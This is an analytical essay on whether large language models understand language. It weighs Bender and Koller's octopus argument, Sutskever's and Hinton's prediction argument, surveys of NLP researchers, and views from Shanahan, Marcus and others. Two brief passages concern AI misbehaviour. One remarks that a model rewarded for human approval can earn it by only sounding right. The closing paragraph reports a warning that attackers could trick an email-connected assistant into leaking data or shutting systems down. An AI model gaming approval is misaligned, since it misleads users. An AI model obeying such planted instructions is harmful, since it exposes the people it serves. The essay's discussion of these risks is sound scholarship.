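Christopher Manning rejects step 2. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a standard twentieth-century position in the philosophy of language, and that it is too narrow. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), he uses the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, to show how contexts can give a word its meaning. Somebody who has held a shehnai has a reasonable idea of what the word means. Somebody who has only come across the word in a story about shehnai players sitting at the entrance to a house before a wedding also has some idea, and knows things about shehnais that the first person may not. On this account, meaning comes in degrees, and a model trained on a million sentences containing a word could have learned a good deal of its meaning.

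On their panel in July 2022, Bender and Manning applied these views to children. Manning called a child's learning "self-supervised", the term engineers use for training a model to predict its own data. Bender said children learn in a relationship with the people who care for them. She invoked the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and described language as at least two people attending to the same thing and working towards agreement on what one of them has communicated. Manning granted that people also communicate with their faces and tilts of the head, but thought this added only "marginal" information.

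Bender draws on Wittgenstein, even though his slogan that meaning is use sounds like Manning's view. She and Koller had argued in 2020 that by "use" Wittgenstein meant what people do with words in the world, and that a record of which words appear near which others is only a trace of that.

They have a stronger answer to the shehnai example. A reader who learns the word from a story already knows what a pipe is and has probably been to a wedding, so they can link the new word to words they already connect to experience. A language model has no such words to build on. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Manning's account allows for a solution, since his network of connections can include links to objects as well as to other words. A modest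 number of such links might be enough to connect the remaining words to the world.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill make another objection to the argument in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They defend the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role, or how it relates to all the other concepts in the same mind. People understand the word "justice" though they cannot point to justice, and they understand "unicorn" though unicorns do not exist. If meaning depends on role, researchers cannot tell whether a model has meanings from its training data, design or training task. They would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

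The unicorn example does not undermine Bender and Koller's argument, because they never required a physical object and allow intents about imaginary worlds. The rest of the objection is more serious. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Both they and Bender could accept that O would not recognise a coconut but has learned how "coconut" relates to "rope". They would then disagree mostly about whether to call what O has learned "meaning". But Bender and Koller tried to settle the issue from a description of the training data, which cannot work if a model's internal states matter at all. Piantadosi and Hill seem to be right on that point, and experiments on internal representations have since become some of the most useful evidence in the dispute.

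### When the octopus answers sensibly

GPT-2 gave no useful advice about the bear. By 2023 GPT-4 could give sensible advice, such as not running, backing away slowly and looking as large as possible, and today's chatbots can also suggest what to do with the sticks. Many people think this refutes the octopus argument.

A language model's good advice about bears is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument than it seems. The model learned from a web full of such advice, whereas O, the octopus in their thought experiment, had only overheard two castaways chatting. Bender and Koller also considered an octopus that memorises a good reply to every message. They objected that people constantly find new things to say about their changing lives, so no stock of replies would be large enough. Researchers can therefore test their view, since it implies that a model with only form to go on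 should fail once a situation is new enough.

Bender's more recent writing makes the view harder to check. Her 2026 article returns to a famous pair of sentences in which the police deny protestors a permit because *they feared* violence or because *they advocated* it. A translator into French has to decide who "they" are, since the police would be "elle" and the protestors might be "ils". Bender writes that patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but that the general case requires understanding the text and social knowledge of the world it describes. Large models now get most such pronouns right. She can attribute this or any other success to the patterns, while a failure still looks like proof that understanding is missing.

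If good advice about a bear would not show that O understands, then her side should not have made bad advice the climax of the story. The most defensible version of the argument drops the bear example and relies on O's inability to pick out the coconut. This version doesn't predict what a model will get wrong, so new releases can't refute it, but for the same reason a list of embarrassing chatbot errors doesn't support it.

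### Pictures and human feedback

Step 5 is no longer true of most chatbots. GPT-4 could take images as input, and models in 2026 routinely train on pictures paired with words. Companies also fine-tune them on human preferences. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that "stochastic parrot" originally referred to models that had only learned to continue text, which are nothing like today's.

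Bender and Koller had already conceded that a system could conceivably learn meaning from data that connects form to something else, to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. A learner can tell roughly what "dog" refers to from a captioned photograph, and their test with the photographs was unfair because it lacked this connection. A human rater's ranking also carries some information about intent, because it reflects what someone who typed the prompt might have hoped to get, though the information is crude, as raters may prefer an answer because it is polite or long.

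In her 2026 article, Bender maintains that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are still, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". The 2020 argument doesn't establish this for models that have also learned from images and from people's preferences, so the claim needs new support. It would not be enough to argue that pixels are only more form because a network receives them, like words, as lists of numbers. Light reaches a human brain as nerve signals, and people can still encounter a dog by seeing it.

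### "And so r u"

Ever since Altman posted his joke that people are stochastic parrots too, Bender has given a reply that is partly factual and partly moral. The factual part is that people do not just emit words according to probability. The woman chased by the bear types "help" because she wants to live and expects B to know what to do, not because the word tends to follow "bear".

The moral objection is that the comparison dehumanises people. Bender raised it in a 2022 lecture in Toronto, well before the joke. Weil reports that she defined dehumanisation as both failing to perceive another human as fully human and the experience of being treated that way. Her main target was the metaphor of the brain as a computer. She quoted Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who wrote that it allows the human mind "less complexity than is owed" and credits the computer with too much wisdom. A man in the audience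 asked why being human should matter so much, since some humans are awful and his dog was pretty great. Bender answered that people deserve a certain moral respect just for being human. She has since made it a rule not to argue with anyone who won't accept her humanity as a starting point.

The point has become more central to her work. In slides for a talk, Bender (2025) follows the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" with definitions of dehumanisation. In the public lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) lists several ways she thinks the making and selling of AI dehumanises people, starting with the computer metaphor and including "ghost work", the hidden labour behind the products.

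Bender's 2026 article gives earlier examples of people comparing themselves to machines. Descartes described the nerves as hydraulic machinery in the seventeenth century, Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano in the nineteenth, and twentieth-century scientists compared it to telephone wiring and then to computers. People seem to describe themselves in terms of whatever machine impresses them at the time. Bender also suspects that Altman applied "stochastic parrot" to everyone to make the phrase harmless, because it undercut his claim to be building artificial intelligence.

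This is a good reason to distrust the joke, but it does not prove the joke wrong. An idea can be fashionable, convenient for the person who repeats it and bad for how people treat one another, and still be true. The factual reply has to show that the joke is wrong, and it succeeds against the joke as Altman wrote it. It is less effective against a more careful opponent, who thinks that prediction is part of how people understand language and might also give a machine some understanding.

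### Where Bender stands in 2026

Bender's position has hardly changed since 2020, and she argued much the same in a 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of *Sparks*. She now puts more emphasis on the reader. In her 2026 article, she cites research in linguistics suggesting that readers combine the words with everything they believe about the author and ask what such a person must have been trying to convey, rather than unpacking meaning that the author packed into the words, as many people suppose. To make sense of language at all, she writes, "we have to imagine a mind behind the text". People do this by reflex, even when a program produced the text. A chatbot that takes turns and calls itself "I" strengthens the illusion, and Bender calls the result a parlour trick.

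She is also unconvinced by claims about what models can do, which she thinks extrapolate from scores on a limited set of tests. Where others see reasoning, she suspects that the system is only modelling the distribution of word forms and that the people testing it are misinterpreting the results. Bender and Inie (2026) apply this view to everyday language in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They want writers to describe what people build and use a system to do, and to attribute the actions to those people.

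Bender's bluntest statements are her weakest. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes her telling a college audience in November 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. She may have meant that the training task rewards likely text without guaranteeing truth, which is correct. But a Magic 8 Ball gives one of twenty stock answers whatever the question, while chatbots answer ordinary factual questions correctly far more often than chance could explain. Their output is therefore connected to the facts somehow, even if only through what people have written.

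In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Margaret Mitchell (2026) argues that the phrase describes language models but not the larger "AI systems" that companies build around them. She writes that it was designed to name an error in logic. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that fluent language models are intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that this is a real trap but doubts that the phrase was originally about it. The 2021 text mostly supports Mitchell, because its definition of the phrase comes at the end of a discussion of why readers find coherence in a model's output.

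### Parrots in a flock

By 2026 many AI products were agents, systems in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, often with other copies of the model checking the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, proposed calling such a system a "stochastic flock". He thought the "stochastic parrot" description still held, and that combining models only made it more tempting to see thought in the output. He also urged critics to stop pretending that the systems don't work. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) criticized the new metaphor because a flock of starlings has no leader, while some systems of agents have software that directs the others.

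Salvaggio soon had doubts about using parrots to explain agents. In *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he writes that people often stop listening as soon as they hear the phrase "stochastic parrot". He also has a small quibble with "without any reference to meaning", since media studies scholars define meaning in ways that would include what language models do. Bender replied on social media that the hostility to the metaphor was not unrelated to misogyny, and asked him to consider what privilege allowed him to walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the hostility. Bender had at first stopped reading his flock article after its opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing". When she later read it, she asked what he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring "advancing". He had written the article to defend her work, and after the exchange he could not tell where they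 disagreed.

Coding agents pose a problem for the argument that language models handle form without meaning. The imaginary model in Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment could not learn what programs mean because it never saw one run. A coding agent runs its programs and sees the output, and developers now train models on the results of such runs. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, which is the information these models now get. Running code doesn't connect them to physical things such as coconuts or bears, but for Java it removes the condition that made the thought experiment's test unfair.

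## The case that predicting text requires understanding

Bender and Koller concluded that a language model could not learn meaning from the text it trains on. Some of the best-known builders of neural networks reasoned instead from the model's task, and thought that nothing could predict difficult text accurately without working out something about its subject.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made this case on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and neither was a neutral observer. Alan D. Thompson published an edited transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever in Toronto and left Google that year, made much the same case on television in October.

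### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and plenty of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal who did it, and the model has to predict the next word, the criminal's name.

The less probability a network gives to the correct next word, the larger its training penalty. Suppose a detective story has four suspects and the next word is the culprit's name. A network that has learned only who the characters are might give each suspect a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. One that has put the clues together might give the culprit 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. Training therefore favours the network that can solve the crime. Sutskever thought perhaps the most important improvement in GPT-4 was that it predicted the next word more accurately, which he took to mean that it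 understood more.

Spelled out, the reasoning that he and Hinton share goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next, across an enormous variety of text.
2. People wrote that text about something. The next token often depends on who committed the murder, what a sum comes to or why somebody is angry.
3. Memorised phrases help with common wording, but most sentences are new.
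4. Beyond a certain accuracy, a network can therefore improve only by representing the things the text depends on.
5. Training favours networks that do this, and a network that does it understands the text to some degree.

GPT-3 has too few parameters to memorise every plausible sentence. If only ten continuations were plausible at each place in a twenty-token sentence, there would still be 10²⁰ possible sentences, more than 500 million for each parameter. A network that does well on new sentences must therefore use a more compact method than storing them.

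Sutskever called this compression, and there is some mathematics behind the word. Let p stand for the real probabilities of the next token in human writing and q for the model's. Then

average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, because people are not wholly predictable. D(p‖q) is zero when the model's probabilities match the real ones and positive otherwise. The same penalty also determines how small a file the model could compress the text into. Sutskever said that a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress it very well. He described text as "a projection of the world", much as a shadow is a projection of an object. Many shadows from different angles reveal far more about the object than one does.

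He could cite an early result from OpenAI. Before the first GPT, researchers there trained a smaller network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit inside it that tracked whether a review was favourable. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from inside the network, but it is an easy case, since individual words like "love" and "refund" indicate whether a review is favourable.

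Sutskever's example of colours is a better answer to Bender and Koller, though he didn't mention them. Networks trained only on text can place red closer to orange than to blue, and blue closer to purple than to yellow. He thought this was because visual information gradually gets into text. People hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, so they rely heavily on sight to learn about the world, but a network can train on trillions. He thought more text could make up for less vision, and doubted that there was a sharp line between what text can and cannot teach.

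That seems right about how colours relate to one another, but it doesn't quite show that the octopus could learn what "coconut" refers to. A network could learn all the relations between colours and still have nothing to connect "red" with the look of a tomato. Sutskever himself allowed that vision adds things text does not capture.

### Hinton's yellow rooms

Hinton put the argument more strongly in a *60 Minutes* interview with Scott Pelley (transcript in CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). He granted that chatbots are just trying to predict the next word, but thought it crazy to conclude from this that they are not intelligent. "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately," he said.

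To demonstrate, Hinton typed a puzzle into GPT-4. In the puzzle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. The answer also included two reasons not to paint the yellow rooms white: it would waste resources, and the colour might be off when the yellow faded. Hinton said he hadn't even thought of that.

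The main answer is good. To reach it, a person would have to combine the fading time with the deadline and see that blue rooms need different treatment. The extra warning that impressed Hinton is the weakest part, because yellow paint under a proper coat of white is hidden whether or not it fades. The warning reads like ordinary decorating advice, as a critic would expect from a program that is good at sounding sensible.

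One correct answer also can't show how the program reached it. The obvious check is to change a detail. If yellow paint took three years to fade, the yellow rooms would need repainting too, and a program that had merely associated "fades" with "leave it alone" would get this wrong. Hinton didn't try this on air. In 2025 he gave GPT-4 another riddle for CBS, about a girl called Sally who has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. Those two sisters are Sally and one other girl, so Sally has one sister, but GPT-4 answered two. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) reports that he admitted trusting the program more than he should. Neither this mistake nor the correct answer about paint settles whether GPT-4 understands what it reads.

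Hinton also told Pelley that these systems have experiences in the same sense as people do. The argument from prediction doesn't support that claim, because a network could need a model of paint to predict sentences about paint without having any experiences.

### What "understand" means here

Hinton and Sutskever use "understanding" in a functional sense. A system understands paint to the extent that something inside it lets it do what understanding paint is useful for, such as answering new questions about paint and changing an answer when a relevant detail changes. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it doesn't depend on whether the system is a brain or a computer, or on whether it learned from direct experience or from text.

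Sébastien Bubeck relied on the same sense but put more weight on behaviour. He had tested GPT-4 during its development, and he and his co-authors hoped *Sparks* would leave readers wondering how much more there is to true understanding than improvising well. A month later he lectured on the question at Bender's university. According to its abstract, the lecture, Bubeck (2023), *First Contact*, would discuss whether artificial "INTELLIGENCE has arrived".

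Understanding, in Bender's sense, requires more than performance. It also requires reference, which is a connection between words and things, and intent. The blog post *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding* argues that her distinction between form and meaning is the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad illustrated with his Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. On intent, Bender asks in slides for a 2024 lecture, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, which devices can recognise what a person is trying to communicate. She says a calculator can to a limited degree, because pressing its keys expresses a wish to know the result of a sum. She says a virtual assistant can too, within the range of actions it can take, but her answer for ChatGPT is "No."

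This ranking is backwards by the functional standard, since a calculator can do one narrow thing and ChatGPT can discuss almost anything. It makes sense if understanding means connecting words to something other than words. A flight-booking system connects "Boston" to an entry in a database and can act on it. But a language model that books flights or runs code makes such connections too, so by Bender's test its understanding should be rated at least "limited", like the assistant's. She could reply that programmers decided in advance what each request to the assistant would mean, and that nobody did this for the language model. Her test would then depend on who made the connection as well as on whether there is one.

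Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls one position "axiomatic rejection" and the other "the duck test", which judges a model by its behaviour. He finds that both have surprisingly radical consequences. Axiomatic rejection implies that nothing a text-trained model does could ever count as evidence of understanding. A pure duck test would credit a gigantic table of stored answers with understanding, if anyone could build one. Hinton and Sutskever's argument avoids the second problem because it concerns what happens inside the network. For the same reason, good behaviour alone can't confirm their argument.

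### Where the argument can fail

The detective novel is a good test only if a network can't find the culprit without working through the clues. Detective writers seldom make the obvious suspect guilty. A network that has learned this pattern, but understands nothing about the plot, might give the least suspicious character a probability of 0.5. If that character is guilty, the network's penalty falls from 1.39 to 0.69, which is more than half the improvement available from solving the crime. It may do even better on a famous novel, because reviews and study guides reveal the ending.

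In *Further Trouble in Hinton City*, Marcus offers evidence that real models rely on shortcuts. He cites a study in which trivial changes to tests, such as reordering multiple-choice answers or inserting special characters, changed scores enough to alter the rankings of models. He argues that a system with deep understanding would not be so easily affected. This is a fair point, but the format of a question can affect people's answers too. The result suggests that the models' understanding was unreliable or shallow, so they may still have had some.

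Another difficulty is that a network's score is an average over all tokens. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime lowers the training penalty by about 1.28 on a single token. If the book has 5,000 commas and the network gets slightly better at placing them, lowering the penalty by just 0.01 on each, the total reduction is 50, or about forty times as much. A network can therefore become a much better predictor on average while remaining very bad at the rare tokens that depend on following a plot. Sutskever's example shows that understanding would help with prediction, but an improvement in the average score could have come from better comma placement.

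Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who also co-wrote *Sparks*, found missing structure of this kind in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a model on invented biographies and then taught it to answer questions about half of the people. The model could give someone's birthday as 2 October 1996, but it could not answer who was born on 2 October 1996. Nor could it reliably say whether the year was even unless it first wrote the year down. The first failure probably occurs because, if every biography gives the name before the date, prediction only requires going from names to dates, and training does not reward a network for also going the other way. A person who knew the same facts would normally expect to use them in both directions. The second failure is milder, since writing the year down first fixes it, and Sutskever had told Huang that asking a network to "think out loud" was extremely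 effective.

Even a large reward for an internal model would not guarantee that training finds one. Hinton told Pelley that designing a learning algorithm is a bit like designing the principle of evolution, but evolution doesn't always find the best design. It has rewarded good eyesight for hundreds of millions of years, yet people and all other vertebrates still have a blind spot in each eye, though octopuses do not. Training also works by small improvements to an existing network, so it may be unable to reach some useful arrangements.

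None of this shows that the models lack understanding. *Against LLM Reductionism* criticises sceptics for often inferring from the training task that a model can only be matching patterns. It argues that nobody knows whether prediction is a good description of how the models work inside, or which abilities training on prediction can produce. Hinton's "you have to" is too strong for the same reason. Training on prediction tends to push a network towards representing what the text is about, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out how far it does so. Some have done this, starting with a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

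### After the first stage

Chatbots go through a second stage of training after learning to predict text, but both sides in 2023 often argued as if prediction were all a chatbot had learned. Sutskever told Huang that this second stage communicates "what it is that we want it to be". In the May 2023 blog post *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why*, Carpenter complains that a popular explanation of language models underplays the later training, which "took GPT-3 to ChatGPT".

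By 2026, several people had written essays objecting to the phrase "next-token predictor". For her column in The Argument, Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2 on her laptop, without any fine-tuning, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as part of a story in which a Mrs Taylor buried the question among some old documents. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Boris the Brave (2026) likewise objects that the term refers only to the first stage of training.

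Piper is right about the training, but her demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because GPT-2 was tiny and old as well as untuned. Larger models could answer plenty of questions before tuning if the prompt was laid out as a quiz. She also credits the later stages of training with almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots, whereas Sutskever said in 2023 that the second stage was not teaching the network new knowledge. One of Piper's readers similarly objected under her column that tuning shifts the predictions, but nearly all the information is already in the base model. Piper's claim is probably closer to the truth now than it was in 2023, because developers now train models at length on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which improves what the models can do as well as how they respond.

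The reader also insisted that a tuned model is still a next-token predictor. It still samples one token at a time, but "prediction" is an odd word for its probabilities, which no longer forecast how an existing text continues.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to the phrase "next-token predictor" even for the first stage of training, because it confuses levels. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, argues that at any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is also a predictor, of the next thing they will sense, and that at the levels where people are more than that, the AI is too. Hinton had made a similar point about writing in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he tells an interviewer that halfway through a sentence a word comes to mind because it fits, and that the writer has "no idea" why it did. Comparing people to predictors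 in this way relies on a disputed theory of the brain. A more modest version of the argument, which doesn't need that theory, is that knowing what a system was rewarded for doesn't tell anyone what it does to earn the reward.

Piper's correction is a problem for Hinton as well as for the sceptics. If much of a chatbot's skill comes from later training, an argument about predicting text explains only part of that skill. One can make a similar argument about the later stages, since a network trained to solve new problems or satisfy many different people will often do better if it represents what they are asking about. But that argument has the same gaps. For example, a network rewarded for human approval can earn it by only sounding right.

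### Bender and Bubeck at the museum

On 25 March 2025 Bender and Bubeck debated the question in person at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had by then moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. Eliza Strickland of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked them whether language models really understand or just mimic their training data. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises their answers.

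Bender repeated her argument that a language model trains only on form and that its users supply the meaning. She also said that attributing understanding to a model is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data for checking it must not be hidden.

Bubeck argued the "yes" side and opened by saying that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He said that in a couple of years models had gone from high-school mathematics to problems that no human could solve alone. He did not think benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, could show understanding. He thought that required talking to a system and probing how deep it could go. He also suggested a different question, whether the chatbot had helped its user understand something.

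Bender and Bubeck agreed on more than the title of the event suggests. Bender thought benchmarks always leave out most of the world, and Bubeck had already said they can't show understanding. When Strickland mentioned an article about chatbot therapists becoming "stressed" by people's traumas, Bender said imagining a mind in a chatbot leads people to make bad decisions. Bubeck conceded that treating chatbots as human was "not great" and wanted a better vocabulary. He disliked the term "AI" because he thought the models were intelligent in a different way from people. At the end he said that the models were both parrot and spark, that understanding was a continuum, and that the balance was shifting.

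Bender could not accept that understanding is a continuum and that the models are already some way along it. If understanding requires intent or reference, more skill with words does not bring a model any closer to it. She and Bubeck also wanted the answer for different purposes. Bubeck closed by advising people to try the tools and judge their value for themselves, and Bender by urging people to refuse them, especially in schools, hospitals and courts, where she thought synthetic text was worse than nothing. Her conclusion doesn't follow from a lack of understanding, since schools and hospitals use calculators every day, and calculators understand very little on anyone's account. It needs evidence about how language models perform in those places.

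Bubeck's position also had a weakness. If people can judge understanding only by talking to a system, they can be misled, as the people who confided in ELIZA were. A viewer commenting in *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), an online discussion of the event, was surprised at how much of Bubeck's case seemed to consist of trying something he was fairly sure was not in the training data, seeing it work and concluding that the model understood. The audience could not check the training data, which Bubeck's employer held.

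## Researchers who agreed with neither camp

Bender and Bubeck disagreed about both the models and what people should do with them. Other researchers combined these opinions differently. Some thought language models were shallow but still feared them, while others thought the models had some understanding but saw no urgent threat to human survival.

Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute surveyed the argument in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which *PNAS* published in 2023. They write that AI researchers used to agree that machines did not understand the data they processed, and that language models ended this agreement. They quote Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thought such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", and, on the other side, *AI and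 the limits of language*, in which Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote that a system trained only on language would never approach human intelligence, even if it trained until "the heat death of the universe". Yet Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 against making extinction a global priority, and LeCun did not belong to the ethics camp.

### What language researchers thought in 2022

Mitchell and Krakauer took their evidence of an even split from a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP). Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, collected answers in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, they counted only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. (Mitchell and Krakauer mistakenly give 480 as the base for the main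 result.)

Of the respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..."

The statement is about what some model could do in principle, so a person could agree and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Almost half of the respondents disagreed, which was the stronger commitment because it comes close to Bender and Koller's conclusion that no amount of text is enough. When the statement allowed for training on images and other data, agreement rose to 67%. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt, so part of the split may have been about what the word means.

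The sample also overrepresented Americans, who were more likely to agree. They made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Among American respondents, 61% agreed, compared with 31% of Europeans and, by implication, about 37% of all non-Americans. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample and the agreement rates of Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, about 45% of all respondents would have agreed.

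Some 36% of the survey's respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This view was at most weakly correlated with the belief that a text-trained model could understand language, although the two would have gone together if researchers had split into two camps. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between questions on different topics, and this pair isn't among them, so its correlation can't have been much above 0.28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Women were less likely than men to think such a model could understand language (37% against 58%), but more likely than respondents as a whole to find a catastrophe plausible (46% against 36%).

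Michael and colleagues also looked for sets of opinions that tended to go together. The largest set, about the value of making models bigger, explained only 11.7% of the variation in the answers. Another combined the safety camp's concern about AGI with two concerns from the parrots paper, carbon emissions and easily misused systems. The researchers found a loose division between optimists and pessimists about language models, but concluded that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

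### A different kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer thought that both sides might be asking too narrow a question. On their account, people understand things through concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what. Their example from science is the move from Ptolemy's complicated epicycles to Newton's short explanation of planetary motion by gravity. A language model instead learns an enormous number of statistical correlations, and can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

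They also warn that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. BERT, the Google model, did nearly as well as people on a test of arguments. One question gave an argument for letting felons vote, which mentioned somebody who had stolen a car at 17, and asked whether the argument fitted better with "car theft is a felony" or "car theft is not a felony". Other researchers found that words such as "not" in the answer choices helped predict the right one. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

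BERT was a small model, and this kind of failure suggests that it didn't understand the arguments. But Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if correlations on a far larger scale let a model do everything that understanding lets people do, or even things people can't. They suggest that AI researchers may have created new modes of understanding, each suited to different problems, much as species are adapted to different environments. Large statistical models would do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people would do best where there is little data but the causes are clear.

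*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor offer a way to measure it. It is therefore hard to say what would show that a model lacks the new kind of understanding. The suggestion about which problems suit which kind of mind is more useful because researchers can test it, and because a model's strengths and its odd failures are equally informative under it.

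### Shanahan on what a model "knows"

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London examined the words people use to describe language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer. It would be natural for her to say that both of them knew the answer.

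Shanahan contrasts a chatbot with a person, Bob, who answers Alice's question about where Burundi is. Bob is aware that Alice asked him something, and he wants to inform her. If she doubted him, he could look at a map and change his mind. The language model inside the chatbot computes which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan thinks this is different from knowing where Burundi is. For example, the likely next word after "Twinkle, twinkle" is "little", but knowing this doesn't amount to knowing a fact about the world.

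Shanahan doesn't mind people saying casually that a chatbot knows something, just as they say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Nobody takes this literally about a phone, but people might about a chatbot, so he asks researchers to be careful, especially when they talk to journalists and policymakers. He also distinguishes the bare model, which stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, from the system built around it. Only the whole system could be the kind of thing that has beliefs.

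Shanahan's position sounds close to that of Bender, whose work with Koller he cites, and many readers took it that way. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says they misread him and that he never meant a model is "just" a next-token predictor. His point was that "belief" fits some systems better than others. A simple chatbot can't walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full. The word becomes more appropriate as engineers add image input, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and then a body. By that standard, it already fits the coding agents of 2026 better than it fits a simple chatbot. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, says that contemporary models are "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

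His original paper did go beyond advice about words in one place, where he claimed that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Researchers can test that claim by examining the networks.

### Weak models and real dangers

Gary Marcus had as low an opinion of the models as almost anyone in the ethics camp. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, which he wrote as the pause letter came out, he called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, an image he shared with LeCun. But he thought people were wrong to equate the danger of AI with the danger of superintelligence. He worried about "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software that millions of people use and that companies connect to everything else. He argued that the danger depends on how much power a system has, and that power often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the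 world.

This explains how he could sign the pause letter without believing that AGI was close. He did not sign the statement on extinction two months later. In an interview carried by CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he says that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete". He took more seriously the danger that people might use AI to manipulate the markets, that Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and that the dispute might escalate into nuclear war. He asked the executives who had signed the statement why they were working on the technology at all if they believed it could end humanity.

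Marcus was sceptical about progress but still worried about the future. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models, but would not "bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to start preparing, for instance with a global treaty. The Future of Life Institute had defended its letter with much the same argument from uncertainty.

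Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed with Marcus that careless use of unreliable models was dangerous, but they opposed the letter. They thought the models were useful but oversold by companies, partly through scores on exams written for people. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, matches each fear in the letter with a problem that already existed. They answered the letter's warning about floods of propaganda by arguing that producing false text was never the hard part of spreading it, and that people trusting wrong answers was the bigger problem. The technology site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles, mostly financial advice, and later found errors in 41 of them. They answered the letter's concern about machines taking every job by pointing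 to artists whose work companies had used without paying them.

They worried about security rather than runaway superintelligence. In March 2023 they rightly warned that an attacker could trick an assistant with access to somebody's email and other software into leaking data or shutting systems down, and that existing models were already vulnerable. They also thought a pause would fail because the technology was spreading too easily. A compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate the products that companies built with models, under product safety and consumer protection rules.

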